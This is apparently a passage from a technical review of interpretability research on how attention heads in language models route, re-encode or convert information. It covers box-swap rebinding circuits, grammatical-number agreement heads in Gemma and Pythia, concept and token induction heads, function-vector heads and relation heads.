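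Tang and colleagues couldn't tell which of these happens. To test whether the removal sentence passes on the object's place in the list, as additions do, they patched in activations from a sentence that removed the object at a different place. The model gave the predicted answer at most about 15 per cent of the time, so place in the list can't be the main signal.

### Swapping the contents of two boxes

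Swaps test routing more cleanly because all the objects remain and only their boxes change. One team gave Gemma and Llama models short texts with lettered boxes, an instruction to swap the contents of two boxes, and a question about one of the boxes.

They first tested when the model applies the swap. Patching in activations at the full stop after the instruction mainly affected answers about the box the instruction referred to. Patching at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect on answers about every box. The model therefore seems to encode the swap when it processes the instruction but compute the result when it answers, much as Tang and colleagues found for other operations.

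Path patching identified a rebinding circuit of 38 of the 672 heads in Gemma-2 9B. The circuit answered 89 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 100 per cent for the full model and 34 per cent for the same number of random heads. But the right object's average lead over the alternatives fell from 8.87 logits in the full model to 2.76 in the circuit, so the other heads also contribute. The largest group in the circuit has 17 heads, which the team calls dereferencers because they seem to follow a pointer to an object.

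To test whether these heads route, the researchers transplanted their attention patterns from one text to another. Suppose that in the original text the answer is "cup", and the rabbit is in another box. In a second text, with different objects, the swap makes the answer "egg", which is at the position that "rabbit" has in the original. The test then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the second text and save the heads' attention weights, but not their values.
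2. Run it on the original text with those weights in place of its own. The values still come from the original text.
3. Compare the logits of "rabbit" and "egg" with those from an ordinary run.

If the heads act as routers, they should now read from the rabbit's position and make "rabbit" more likely. In Gemma-2 9B, the logit of the object at the newly indicated position rose by 6.79, which multiplies its odds relative to a word whose logit didn't change by nearly 900. The logit of the other text's answer rose by only 0.26.

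The large rise is direct evidence that the position these heads read affects the answer. The small rise is less informative, because attention weights contain no information about eggs that the heads could pass on. The test also does not show whether the heads write "rabbit" in its final form or later components decode it from their output.

### Shifting queries and keys

The researchers also tested how the dereferencers select which position to attend to. If a head matches a binding ID in its query with one in its keys, changing either should redirect its attention, and changing both in the same way should leave its attention where it was. They estimated the difference between two IDs by averaging over 100 texts with different words, then added that difference to the queries, the keys, or both.

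The table's attention column gives the change in the log of the ratio of attention on the new positions to attention on the old ones. A change of 2.66 multiplies that ratio by about 14. The logit column gives the change in the difference between the new object's logit and the original answer's.

| Change in Gemma-2 9B | Attention | Logits |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.48 |
| Queries | 2.66 | 4.25 |
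| Keys at boxes and objects | 2.08 | 3.51 |
| Keys at boxes only | 1.92 | 0.04 |
| Keys at objects only | 2.25 | 4.35 |
| Queries and keys together | −0.12 | 1.57 |

The two changes cancel in the attention, as matching predicts. They cancel less completely in the logits, so they may also affect the answer in a way that this measure of attention misses. Changing the keys at the box letters moved attention but hardly affected the answer. This makes sense if the heads copy information from the tokens they attend to, because the answer is an object, not a box letter.

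The other models fit this account less well. In Gemma 12B, the changes also cancelled, but changing the queries alone moved attention by only 0.26. In the Llama models, the keys seem to carry most of the binding information. For Llama-3B, changing the keys moved attention by 1.32, changing the queries moved it by −0.46, and changing both moved it by 1.69. The result was almost the same on questions that the model answered correctly, so its mistakes don't explain it. A Llama head still needs information about the question to choose the right box. Its queries may encode that information in a form that an average difference between texts doesn't capture.

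Another result seems to conflict with routing. In the other models, transplants in a different group of heads, the answer retrievers, raised the logit of "egg" and lowered that of "rabbit", even though "egg" wasn't in the original text. Transplanting only attention patterns shouldn't do this. But the paper's appendix labels these results "head patching", which could mean that the researchers replaced the heads' whole outputs. Those outputs would already include information about the egg, so one would expect heads that deliver the answer to raise the logit of "egg". The result counts against routing only if the researchers transplanted attention patterns alone.

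### When an old value wins

In everyday use, the most common change is probably a new value for the same thing, such as a new address or deadline. The old value stays in the text, where heads can still read it. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models repeated updates like these and asked for the current value. Of 333 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-7B, 331 were old values of the right variable.

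Stronger models also make errors when the updates are complicated. With logs of 2,048 operations, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18. Both answered all 40 correctly when the text stated the final situation.

The smaller models still held the new value. In separate tests with changing preferences, when Qwen answered with an old preference, a probe on its last layer still gave the current one an average probability of 84.8 per cent, out of 21 candidates. But Qwen attended relatively more to old values when it made this mistake. Their share of the attention on old and current values was 19.4 percentage points higher than when it answered correctly.

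A model can copy an outdated value even if no single old value gets more attention than the current one. Guo and colleagues show this with a one-layer model in which the chance of copying a value equals the attention on it. If the current value's attention score is 2 higher than that of each of ten old values, it gets about 42 per cent of the attention and the old values together get 58 per cent, so the model gives an outdated answer more often than not.

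To find the cause in a trained model, the researchers studied Pythia-160M, which makes the same errors and is small enough to test head by head. Removing heads that promoted old values corrected 38.4 per cent of these errors, compared with 8.7 per cent for random heads from the same layers. The errors arose mainly because the matching of queries and keys favoured old values, while the value pathway still passed on whatever the heads attended to. Replacing selected inputs to one head's keys with inputs from a successful run closed 75 per cent of the gap between the failed and successful runs in the model's preference for the current value. Replacing random inputs closed 6 per cent.

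Correcting the key at the moment of the update fixed 92.8 per cent of the failures when the question came immediately afterwards, but only 8.7 per cent when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came before the question.

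## Carrying number from subject to verb

Present-tense verbs in English agree in number with the main noun of their subject. In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural, even though the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linguists call a noun like "cabinet", which comes between the main noun and the verb and has the opposite number, an attractor, because it can draw a speaker or a model towards the wrong verb form.

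As with an outdated address, more recent information interferes with the right information. But here a head needs to carry only the subject's number.

The model has to detect the subject's number, carry it to the position before the verb, and predict the matching verb form. Only attention heads can carry the number between positions, but either heads or MLP layers could do the other two steps.

Older recurrent networks had to keep the subject's number in memory while reading the words before the verb. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, trained classifiers to read the number from such a network's internal state. In sentences where the network chose the wrong verb, the classifiers did worse than chance just after the attractor. They were already less accurate at the subject, so part of the problem arose earlier. A transformer can read the subject directly from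 any distance, but it has to select the right noun.

Attractors also make verbs harder for people to process. Earlier studies mostly found that transformers' predictions match human reading times in sentences with attractors, but *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) points out that those studies tested only sentences where the effect occurs, not similar ones where it should be absent.

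### An early search that found no agreement head

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, looked for the responsible components in GPT-2. They wrote openings such as "The mother behind the cars", with 300 for each sentence structure, and compared the probabilities of the two verb forms. If y is the probability of the wrong form divided by that of the right one, the effect of swapping the subject's number is

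total effect = 1 / (y_singular × y_plural) − 1

Suppose the right verb is 40 times as probable as the wrong one with either subject. Both ratios are then 1/40, and the total effect is 40 × 40 − 1 = 1,599. When the verb came straight after the subject, GPT-2's average effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the model's size. A phrase containing another noun lowered the effects, while adverbs such as "gently" raised them.

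The researchers then left the text unchanged and gave one component at a time the value it would have had with the other subject. For individual heads in GPT-2 Small, the effects were negative about as often as positive and mostly summed to nearly zero, so they may have been noise. Setting heads to zero gave more consistent results. One first-layer head mattered in every structure, but it always attended to the second word of the text. Removing heads in the top layers also consistently had an effect, though no single head stood out.

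The pattern was clearer for individual neurons. When the verb came straight after the subject, their effects grew towards the top of the model. When even one adverb came between them, the effects peaked in the first layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 has two agreement mechanisms. The difference may arise because a model predicts each word at the position of the previous one, so when a verb comes straight after its subject, no information has to move between positions.

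The method may have missed heads that carry number to the verb. The paper doesn't make clear whether the swap replaced a head's output or only its attention weights. Changing "key" to "keys" may not change where a head attends, so replacing only the weights would miss a head that carries number in its values. The measure also averages changes in a ratio, and a few extreme sentences can dominate that average. Later studies did find heads that matter for agreement. They replaced each head's whole output at the position before the verb and measured differences in logits or log probabilities. But they also used different models, so better methods may not be the only reason for their different results.

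### A number direction in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) studied Gemma 2B in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*. In their sentences, a clause starting with words like "that embarrassed" separates a subject such as "executive" from "has" or "have". They ran the model on a sentence with a singular or plural subject and patched in outputs from a run on the same sentence with the subject's number switched.

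Head 7 in layer 13 (L13H7) had the largest effect of any head at the last position. Its outputs for singular and plural subjects separated cleanly along one direction, so it writes number roughly as a position on a line, with singular towards one end and plural towards the other.

Most of the direct effect on the verb's logits came from MLP layers 13 to 16, which process the residual stream after Gemma 2B's L13H7 has written to it. One neuron accounted for most of the contribution from MLP layer 13. Like other neurons in Gemma's MLP layers, it can take large negative values as well as positive ones. When the subject was plural, the head's output increased the neuron's activation, which raised the logits of "are" and "were". When the subject was singular, the head's output decreased the activation, which raised the logits of "is", "was" and "has".

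The same head had the largest effect in Spanish. Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the number direction from English sentences and added it to the head's output in Spanish ones. On average, this made the model prefer a plural verb after a singular subject, and subtracting the direction did the opposite. In one example, "son" and "eran" (are and were) replaced "es" and "era" among the top predictions, while most of the other words stayed the same. The direction therefore affects the verb's number without determining which language the verb is in.

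The later MLP layers differed more between the two languages. Layer 17 contributed much more in Spanish than in English, partly through a neuron that promotes plural verbs in several languages other than English. Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 2B each had a similar head with a different label. In Gemma 2 2B, the English direction fully reversed the choice of Spanish verb only when the subject was plural.

Gemma 2B's L13H7 attends broadly across the sentence, so its attention pattern doesn't look like a router's. L17H4, which has a smaller effect, focuses on the subject noun. L13H7 may attend broadly because the subject's number has already spread to other positions. Patching showed that the positions of "that" and the verb after it had received information from the subject by the middle layers. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (Hao, 2023) reports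 a similar result in BERT. There, the number starts at the subject and ends at the verb, but spreads to other positions if the sentence contains further clues to it. If several positions hold the same feature, a head can average over them and still deliver it. Selecting a single position therefore matters less for number than for names, where an average of "Mary" and "John" would be useless.

### One head and 18 neurons in Pythia-1B

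*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) described subject-verb agreement in the Pythia models as handled mostly by MLP layers, with little activity in attention heads. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) traced agreement in more detail in Pythia-1B, which has 16 layers of eight heads each, and found that a single head carries most of the number information from subject to verb.

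Their main test sentences begin like "The guard near the doctors" and come in pairs that differ only in the subject's number. The agreement gap, G, is the average log of the right verb's probability divided by the wrong one's. In Pythia-1B it is 3.48, which makes the right verb about 32 times as probable. Two measures describe how much a component contributes to this gap:

necessity = (G − G_ablated) / G

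sufficiency = (G − G_swapped) / (G − G_other)

The researchers measure necessity by replacing the component's activation with its average, and sufficiency by replacing it with its activation from the other sentence in the pair. G_other is the model's gap on the other sentence, still counting the original verb as right, so here it is −3.48. A sufficiency of 100 per cent means that swapping the component's activation changes the gap as much as swapping the subject does.

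The circuit consists of ten neurons at the subject, one attention head, and eight neurons at the position before the verb. The head is also labelled L13H7, but only by coincidence, since head numbers in different models are unrelated. Replacing the whole circuit with its average lowered the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, so its necessity is 2.72/3.48, or 78 per cent. Swapping it moved the gap to −2.29, so its sufficiency is 5.77/6.96, or 83 per cent.

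| Part of Pythia-1B | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| L13H7 and the 18 neurons | 78% | 83% |
| L13H7 and all neurons in the layers and positions searched | 83% | 88% |
| L13H7 alone | 67% | 68% |
| One dimension of L13H7 | 70.9% | 71.5% |
| The other 255 dimensions of L13H7 | −4.5% | −3.3% |

The second row includes about 6,000 times as many neurons as the first but adds only five percentage points. In another check, the researchers left the circuit unchanged and replaced all the other neurons in those layers and positions with values from different sentences. The gap stayed near 3.5 even when those sentences had subjects of the opposite number.

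To find the single dimension, the researchers trained a search for the direction in the head's 256-dimensional value output that best controls the verb. Such a search can find a direction that controls the output when researchers change it, even though the model doesn't normally rely on it. That is unlikely here, because agreement improved slightly when they replaced everything except this direction (hence the negative percentages in the last row). The head therefore uses one dimension to carry almost all the grammatical number information that affects the verb. The other 255 may carry other information, but the model doesn't need it for agreement.

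### Before and after the head

The neurons on either side of Pythia-1B's L13H7 represent number differently. Average activations for three of them show the change:

| Neuron | Where it acts | Singular | Plural |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3793 in layer 5 | The subject | −0.10 | 3.31 |
| 1160 in layer 14 | Before the verb | −0.06 | 2.88 |
| 4146 in layer 14 | Before the verb | 1.67 | −0.05 |

All ten neurons at the subject behave like the first, responding to plural nouns but barely distinguishing singular nouns from words that aren't nouns. Yao and colleagues call them amplifiers because they add to number information already in the stream. After the head, some neurons respond to plural subjects and others to singular ones. Neuron 1160 promotes "are", "were" and "have", and neuron 4146 promotes "is", "was" and "has".

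Only three of the eight neurons after the head support the right verb. The other five work against it, and replacing them with their average values increased the gap by about a quarter. The negative name movers in GPT-2 Small similarly weaken that model's right answer.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) used sparse autoencoders and found a similar imbalance in the much smaller Pythia-70M. Removing plural features at a plural subject made the model predict a singular verb, and adding them at a singular subject made it predict a plural one. Singular features had less influence. The model seems to mark plural nouns and treat singular as the default. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results.

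In every structure that Finlayson and colleagues tested, GPT-2 favoured the right verb more strongly after plural subjects. They suggested that plural verbs might be GPT-2's default. Marking only plurals might also help explain the result, because a model that does this would have more definite evidence after a plural subject than after a singular one.

### Other sentences and other routes

Yao and colleagues built the circuit from sentences with a prepositional phrase, then tested it on other kinds of sentences. The last row uses 80 real sentence openings from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each opening is paired with a version whose subject has the opposite number.

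| Sentence | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the doctors | 78% | 83% |
| The guard that liked the doctor | 86% | 89% |
| The guard that the doctor liked | 76% | 80% |
| The guard | 67% | 78% |
| WikiText | 73% | 82% |

Sufficiency also stayed between 81 and 88 per cent when the sentences had added adjectives or an opening phrase, or contained nouns and verbs that had not been used to find the circuit. The channel therefore works for many words, as a router's channel should.

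Adding an adverb before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often", cut sufficiency to 42 per cent. The model still chose well, with a gap of 3.70, so other components must have contributed much of that gap. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons after the head may work only when the verb follows a noun. If so, the head could still be carrying the number to "often", where different neurons would read it, but Yao and colleagues haven't tested this.

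Moving activations between sentence types also worked, although activations from short openings such as "The guard" had less effect in longer sentences. In a short opening, the subject is already at the position before the verb, so the head has nothing to carry between positions. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) found that Pythia-70M uses much the same features for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase, while the features for simple agreement overlap less with both.

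The circuit covers only part of the mechanism. Yao and colleagues selected its neurons partly by hand, starting with 21 candidates and removing the three that mattered least, and they don't claim it is the best or smallest possible circuit. Another head, L15H2, carries some of the number information, with a necessity and sufficiency of about 14 per cent. Pythia-1B's L13H7 also takes number from the preposition "near", with about half the effect of the number it takes from the subject. Some earlier component must have moved the number to the preposition, but the circuit doesn't include that step or any neurons at that position.

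### The carrier changes during training

Pythia-1B learned agreement early. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, it chose both verbs correctly in 99.0 per cent of sentence pairs, compared with 94.8 per cent at the end. Between those points, a different head took over carrying number from subject to verb. The table shows the lower of each head's necessity and sufficiency, and roughly how many neurons at the subject it took to reach 50 per cent on both measures.

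| Training step | L15H7 | L15H2 | L13H7 | Subject neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 49% | 31% | under 4% | 555 |
| 8,000 | 43% | 18% | 22% | 42 |
| 18,000 | 25% | 15% | 41% | 21 |
| 50,000 | 9% | 14% | 55% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 4% | 14% | 67% | 31 |

Of the 21 subject neurons at step 18,000, 18 were still in the set at the end, but their effects had shifted from one head to the other. The content and its source were therefore more stable than the head that connected them to the verb.

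Layer 15 is the last layer in Pythia-1B, so at most one MLP layer could process what the early heads wrote. Those heads probably affected the verb's logits more directly. After the task moved to layer 13, more MLP layers could process the number.

But this can't be a general reason for the change. Yao and colleagues also followed ten training runs of Pythia-410M, and the leading head changed in six of them. The new head was in an earlier layer in three runs, a later layer in two, and the same layer in one. The three most important heads changed at least partly in every run. Tigges and colleagues found much the same for choosing between names. The model's method stayed stable while individual heads took on or lost roles. A head's label therefore describes its job in one trained model at one time, and a different component may do that job later.

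### Diffuse heads in GPT-2 Small

Not every search has found such a compact circuit. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (Africa, 2025) gave GPT-2 Small subjects such as "Alice" and "Alice and Bob", then added heads to a circuit one by one, keeping those that improved its accuracy. For a single name, 12 heads chose the right verb 65 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for the full model. For two names joined by "and", 23 heads reached 53 per cent, barely better than guessing, compared with 88 per cent for the full model. When the task combined all the complications, the circuit needed 125 of the model's 144 heads to reach 80 per cent.

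Some of the 12 heads spread their attention across all earlier words, and Africa calls these diffuse subject-scanners. One head attends strongly to "and". In later layers, many heads attend mainly to the first word, which is usually the subject in these short sentences. Africa notes that these heads may simply attend to the first token and have nothing to do with agreement.

These results are weak evidence that agreement needs many heads. The search added heads one at a time, so it could miss heads that help only in combination, and it didn't examine MLP layers. Some settings also test something other than number. In "Alice does not walk", for example, "does" agrees with the subject and "walk" keeps its basic form.

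The poor result for "Alice and Bob" is more informative, because neither name is plural. Some component has to combine the two names, as it must when "them" refers to two people, before a head can carry "plural" to the verb. A search limited to attention heads could easily miss that step.

### Agreement across 29 languages

In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same heads handle agreement in languages with very different verb forms. They gave six models from five families prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: he", translated into each language. They then changed the pronoun and patched one head at a time to see how far each one restored the original verb ending.

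For each language, this produced a map of how much every head in a model mattered. Among the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, maps from the same model had an average correlation of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical patterns. On a broader measure that applied to all the languages, these maps overlapped much less with those for Chinese, Danish, Norwegian and Swedish, whose verbs didn't change in these tests. English came in between, and resembled the languages with changing verbs more in comparisons that involved a form such as "speaks". So what the grammar requires in a particular sentence seems to affect which heads a model uses.

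The heads that mattered most gave the pronoun about 29 per cent of their attention in languages whose verbs change form, and 18 per cent in the others. Heads shared between two languages divided their attention in nearly the same way in both, with a similarity of about 0.93. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers sorted attention into only three groups (the pronoun, the basic verb and everything else), and about 70 per cent went to the last group.

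These prompts are an easier test of routing than ordinary sentences. The subject is always a pronoun next to the verb, with no attractor in between, and the researchers kept only examples that the model got right. They also compared the size of each head's effect, ignoring whether it helped or hurt, and didn't test MLP layers. The results support the idea that the heads are partly shared, but they don't show that those heads write number along a shared direction, as Gemma 2B's L13H7 does in English and Spanish.

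### Does the head change what it carries?

In Gemma 2B and Pythia-1B, a head mostly carries the subject's number, and later MLP layers use it to choose the verb. In Gemma 2B, attention layers also affect the verb's logits directly.

There is less evidence about which components first determine whether the subject is singular or plural. Yao and colleagues suspect that the first MLP layer does this in Pythia-1B. Replacing its output at the subject with an average increased the model's prediction error at the verb by 0.82, while doing the same to layer 5 had almost no effect. But the model may need the first layer to represent the noun at all, so replacing its output could remove the number along with everything else about the noun. How later layers strengthen the number signal is better understood. Attention from the subject to itself contributed only 1.5 per cent of the agreement gap, so MLP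 layers do most of the strengthening.

The head may also change how number is encoded as it carries it from subject to verb. In "The guard near the doctors", the model predicts the verb at "doctors", where the stream already marks that noun as plural, so the head may need to re-encode the number of "guard" to keep it distinct from the number of "doctors". In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found separate features for a plural noun, a plural main subject and a coming plural verb. A head's OV matrix could convert "plural noun" into "plural main subject". The experiments on Pythia-1B show that swapping one dimension of the head changes the verb, but they don't compare how number is encoded before and after the head.

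They also don't show how the head finds the subject. The paired sentences differ only in the subject's number, so even perfect sufficiency wouldn't show that the head ignores the attractor, which is the same in both. Pythia-1B's remaining errors all involve a second noun of the opposite number. Changing only that noun's number would show how much of its number information reaches the verb through the same channel.

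## Heads that generalise, convert or suppress what they read

A head that re-encodes a subject's grammatical number still passes on that number, but other heads output something less like what they read. They may pass on a word's meaning without its spelling, pass on a task instead of a word, convert one word into another, or make the model less likely to predict the word they read.

### Copying the meaning of a word

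An induction head copies one token at a time. That doesn't help a model translate the French "pommes de terre" as "potatoes", because the tokens differ and so does their number. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, searched four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters for heads that copy a whole word or name at once. Take "waxwing", which splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". Their test goes as follows:

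1. Give the model some random tokens followed by "waxwing", then the same random tokens again. Save each head's output at the last repeated token, where "waxwing" should come next.
2. Replace the first half of the prompt with other random tokens, so that "waxwing" no longer appears there, and end the prompt with "w".
3. Insert one head's saved output at its original position, and measure how much more probable "ax" becomes after "w".

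A head that copies only the next token would copy just "w". If the head's output makes "ax" more probable, it has probably copied more of the word, which later components use one position further on. The head's concept copying score is the average of this increase in probability. To find heads that copy single tokens, the researchers replaced the word with random tokens and measured the increase in probability of the very next token.

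Few heads scored high on both measures. The concept heads also didn't seem to copy arbitrary strings of tokens. When the string was random, the largest rise in its second token's probability was at most a third as big. All these effects are small. The top concept head in Llama-2-7B raised the probability by an average of 0.0011, about ten times as much as the next head. The scores can rank heads, but they don't measure how much a model relies on them.

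The two kinds of head also read from different token positions. "Windowpane" splits into "window", "p" and "ane". Before copying it, token heads attend to "window" and concept heads to "ane". Because these models process text from left to right, "ane" is the first position where the residual stream can represent the complete word. Earlier components must have assembled the word's meaning there, so a concept head could be an ordinary router that moves this meaning.

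To see what each kind of head is for, Feucht and colleagues gave the models a list of ten words and the first nine entries of a matching list, such as English translations. They replaced the outputs of the top-scoring heads with averages and checked the first token of the tenth entry. In Llama-2-7B, the results were:

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translations, synonyms, antonyms | Accuracy falls | Little change |
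| Copying random tokens | Little change | Copying fails |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |

A model can still copy English words after losing either its concept heads or its token heads, because it can copy them by meaning or token by token. The two kinds of head were less cleanly separated in two models. In OLMo-2-7B, removing concept heads also hurt the copying of random tokens, and in Pythia-6.9B, removing token heads also hurt translation. Pythia had the least training of the four models, and the researchers suggest that its two routes may not have fully separated.

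Without 32 of its token heads, Llama-2-7B paraphrased text that it would otherwise have repeated. It turned "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines" and dropped "not without pleasure" from the same sentence. Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop as an equivalent line of code. The researchers compare this to a patient who, after a brain injury, read "canary" as "parrot". But the remaining route did not fully replace the missing heads. When OLMo-2 and Pythia had to write out a whole list of English words, instead of just the tenth, they copied none of them.

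The concept heads' outputs don't seem to be specific to any one language. The researchers saved the outputs of 80 concept heads while Llama-2-7B translated "child" from Spanish into Italian, then inserted them while it translated a different word from Japanese into Chinese. The model wrote the Chinese word for "child" instead.

Function-vector heads seem to carry the task rather than the word, and patching them had the opposite effect. When their outputs from a French-to-English prompt were patched into a German-to-Russian prompt, the model produced the right word in English. The same patch failed to switch Chinese to Italian.

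### Carrying a task

Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a model has to infer from the examples that it should give opposites. A function vector represents such a task. Earlier researchers found that inserting the vector for opposites can make a model give opposites even when the prompt contains no examples, as Wang recounts in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026).

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) looked for the heads that help a model learn a task from examples in its prompt. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task, and replaced the head's output with its average. The head's function-vector score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer. Averaging removes most information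 about particular words, so any rise should come mainly from information about the task.

This is further from copying than anything a concept head does, because no single word in the prompt states the task. Neither "hot" nor "cold" means "give the opposite". Either an earlier component records how the two words are related, perhaps at the position of "cold", and the head copies that record, or the head builds the task by combining what it reads from several positions. The score doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

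Several heads can each perform part of a task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies prompts in which every sum is one too high, such as 2 + 2 = 5. It uses path patching to find a circuit much like the induction circuit, except that the last heads write an operation, "add one", at the equals sign. Each head's output changes the logits in its own way, and the full operation appears only when the outputs are added together. The paper reports similar evidence in Llama and Mistral models.

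### Which heads does learning from examples depend on?

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* credited induction heads with much of a model's ability to use context. Later studies differ on whether that ability includes learning a task from a few examples.

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In their letter tasks, the model had to label sequences "Foo" if they followed a pattern and "Bar" if they were random. The pattern could be repetition (X H X H), recursion (V D D D) or centre-embedding (X B V B X). In a word task, the labels distinguished pairs such as "grape shark", a fruit and an animal, from pairs such as "couch soldier", a piece of furniture and a profession. The researchers took the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, replaced their outputs with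 averages, and compared the effect with that of removing random heads from the same layers. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3-8B with ten examples, in per cent, where guessing would score 50.

| Task | Full model | Top 3% of induction heads removed | Only their induction pattern blocked | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3 | 51.5 | 58.7 | 79.7 |
| Recursion | 91.5 | 52.9 | 58.9 | 84.6 |
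| Centre-embedding | 80.4 | 50.7 | 52.3 | 71.5 |
| Word pairs | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |

Removing just the top 1 per cent of heads, about ten, cut accuracy on repetition to 59.7 per cent. It also hurt performance on ordinary language tasks. When the model judged whether a sentence was subjective, removing these heads cut the benefit of having ten examples by 63.8 per cent, compared with 11.8 per cent for random heads.

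For the fourth column, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped each token from attending to whatever had followed similar tokens earlier. That did nearly as much damage in the letter tasks, so the heads' contribution depends on where they read. This doesn't prove that they work by induction, because the block also stops the final colon from attending to the labels that followed earlier colons, and function-vector heads may need to read those labels too.

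Yin and Steinhardt argue that earlier studies confused induction heads with function-vector heads. In seven of their 12 models, no head was in the top 2 per cent for both induction and function vectors, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Yin and Steinhardt therefore kept the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads when removing induction heads, and vice versa.

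| | Crosbie and Shutova | Yin and Steinhardt |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 8 and 20 billion parameters | 70 million to 7 billion parameters |
| Share of heads removed | 1% or 3% | 1% to 20% |
| Tasks | Letter and word patterns, seven language tasks | 19 language tasks |
| Control for heads of both kinds | None | Spared the other kind's top 2% |
| Effect of removing induction heads | Much larger than for random heads | Close to random above 1 billion parameters |

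Without this control, Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy substantially with or without the control. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them grew with model size.

The control does not settle what the shared heads do. If one head performs both functions, removing it can't show which one the model needed. Both studies could also be right about their own tasks, because the tasks differ. "Foo" and "Bar" always appear among the examples, so a head can supply the answer by copying a label. In a task such as giving opposites, the answer usually isn't in the prompt, so copying a token usually can't supply it.

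Results are inconsistent even on the letter tasks. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating three induction heads improved performance on the same three patterns, although such ablations easily broke Llama-3.1-8B.

Part of the dispute is about what counts as in-context learning. The 2022 study measured it by how much prediction improves over the course of a text. On that measure, Yin and Steinhardt found instead that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with at least 345 million parameters, though this advantage shrank as models got larger. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds a similar split in three models. Removing function-vector heads hurt learning from examples more in all three, while the harm from removing induction heads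 grew over the course of a text. Induction heads mattered more for predicting later tokens in two of the models, one that had gained layers during training and one that reuses its layers.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared about 1,000 steps into training and function-vector heads at about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction. They suggest that induction may help function-vector heads form, but some of these heads never had high induction scores, and they did not remove induction heads during training to test whether function-vector heads would still form.

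Some heads that respond to a task make the model worse at it. Wang gave Pythia models four labelled pairs of numbers that followed a hidden rule, such as "A if the sum is more than 7, otherwise B". Among the heads sensitive to the labels, some, which Wang calls writers, made the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one. Others, called cancellers, made it less likely. In Pythia-410M, zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent. Removing the writers changed the log ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's by −0.25, and removing the cancellers changed it by +0.29. Removing both left it almost unchanged, so testing these heads only as a group would have made them seem to have no effect.

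In each test, Wang also shuffled the values among the positions that the strongest canceller read, while keeping its attention weights fixed. This removed 52 to 83 per cent of the head's direct effect against the right answer, so the effect depends on the content as well as on where the head attends. The role can change between tasks, as a group of cancellers from one number task helped the model give correct antonyms. The number tasks were also barely within these models' ability, so cancellers may be less harmful where a model performs well.

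### Turning one word into another

When a concept head passes on a meaning, later components can express it in French or English. Other heads seem to convert one word into another directly. One head in Pythia-6.9B promotes "month" in response to "week", and "year" in response to "month". Elhelo and Geva found it with MAPS, their method for inferring a head's function from its OV circuit.

The relations they looked for include translation, grammatical changes and facts about the world. The table shows how many heads met their threshold for some of them:

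| Relation | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-6.9B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name to the same name | 71 | 27 | 14 |
| Country to capital | 60 | 26 | 26 |
| Adjective to comparative ("big" to "bigger") | 45 | 27 | 25 |
| Word to opposite | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Word to first letter | 4 | 13 | 19 |
| Word to synonym | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Word to a word that sounds the same | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In GPT-2 XL, 250 of the 1,200 heads implemented at least one relation. When the researchers replaced the matrices with random ones of similar scale, only five heads did, and none did in the other five models. Most of the heads that implemented a relation were in the middle and upper layers. Between 20 and 36 per cent of them implemented at least one relation in reverse, such as by making a country's capital less likely.

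Elhelo and Geva ran the same zeroing test on these relations as on name copying:

| Accuracy | Pythia-12B | Relation heads removed | Random heads removed | Llama-3.1 70B | Relation heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.29 |
| Country to language | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
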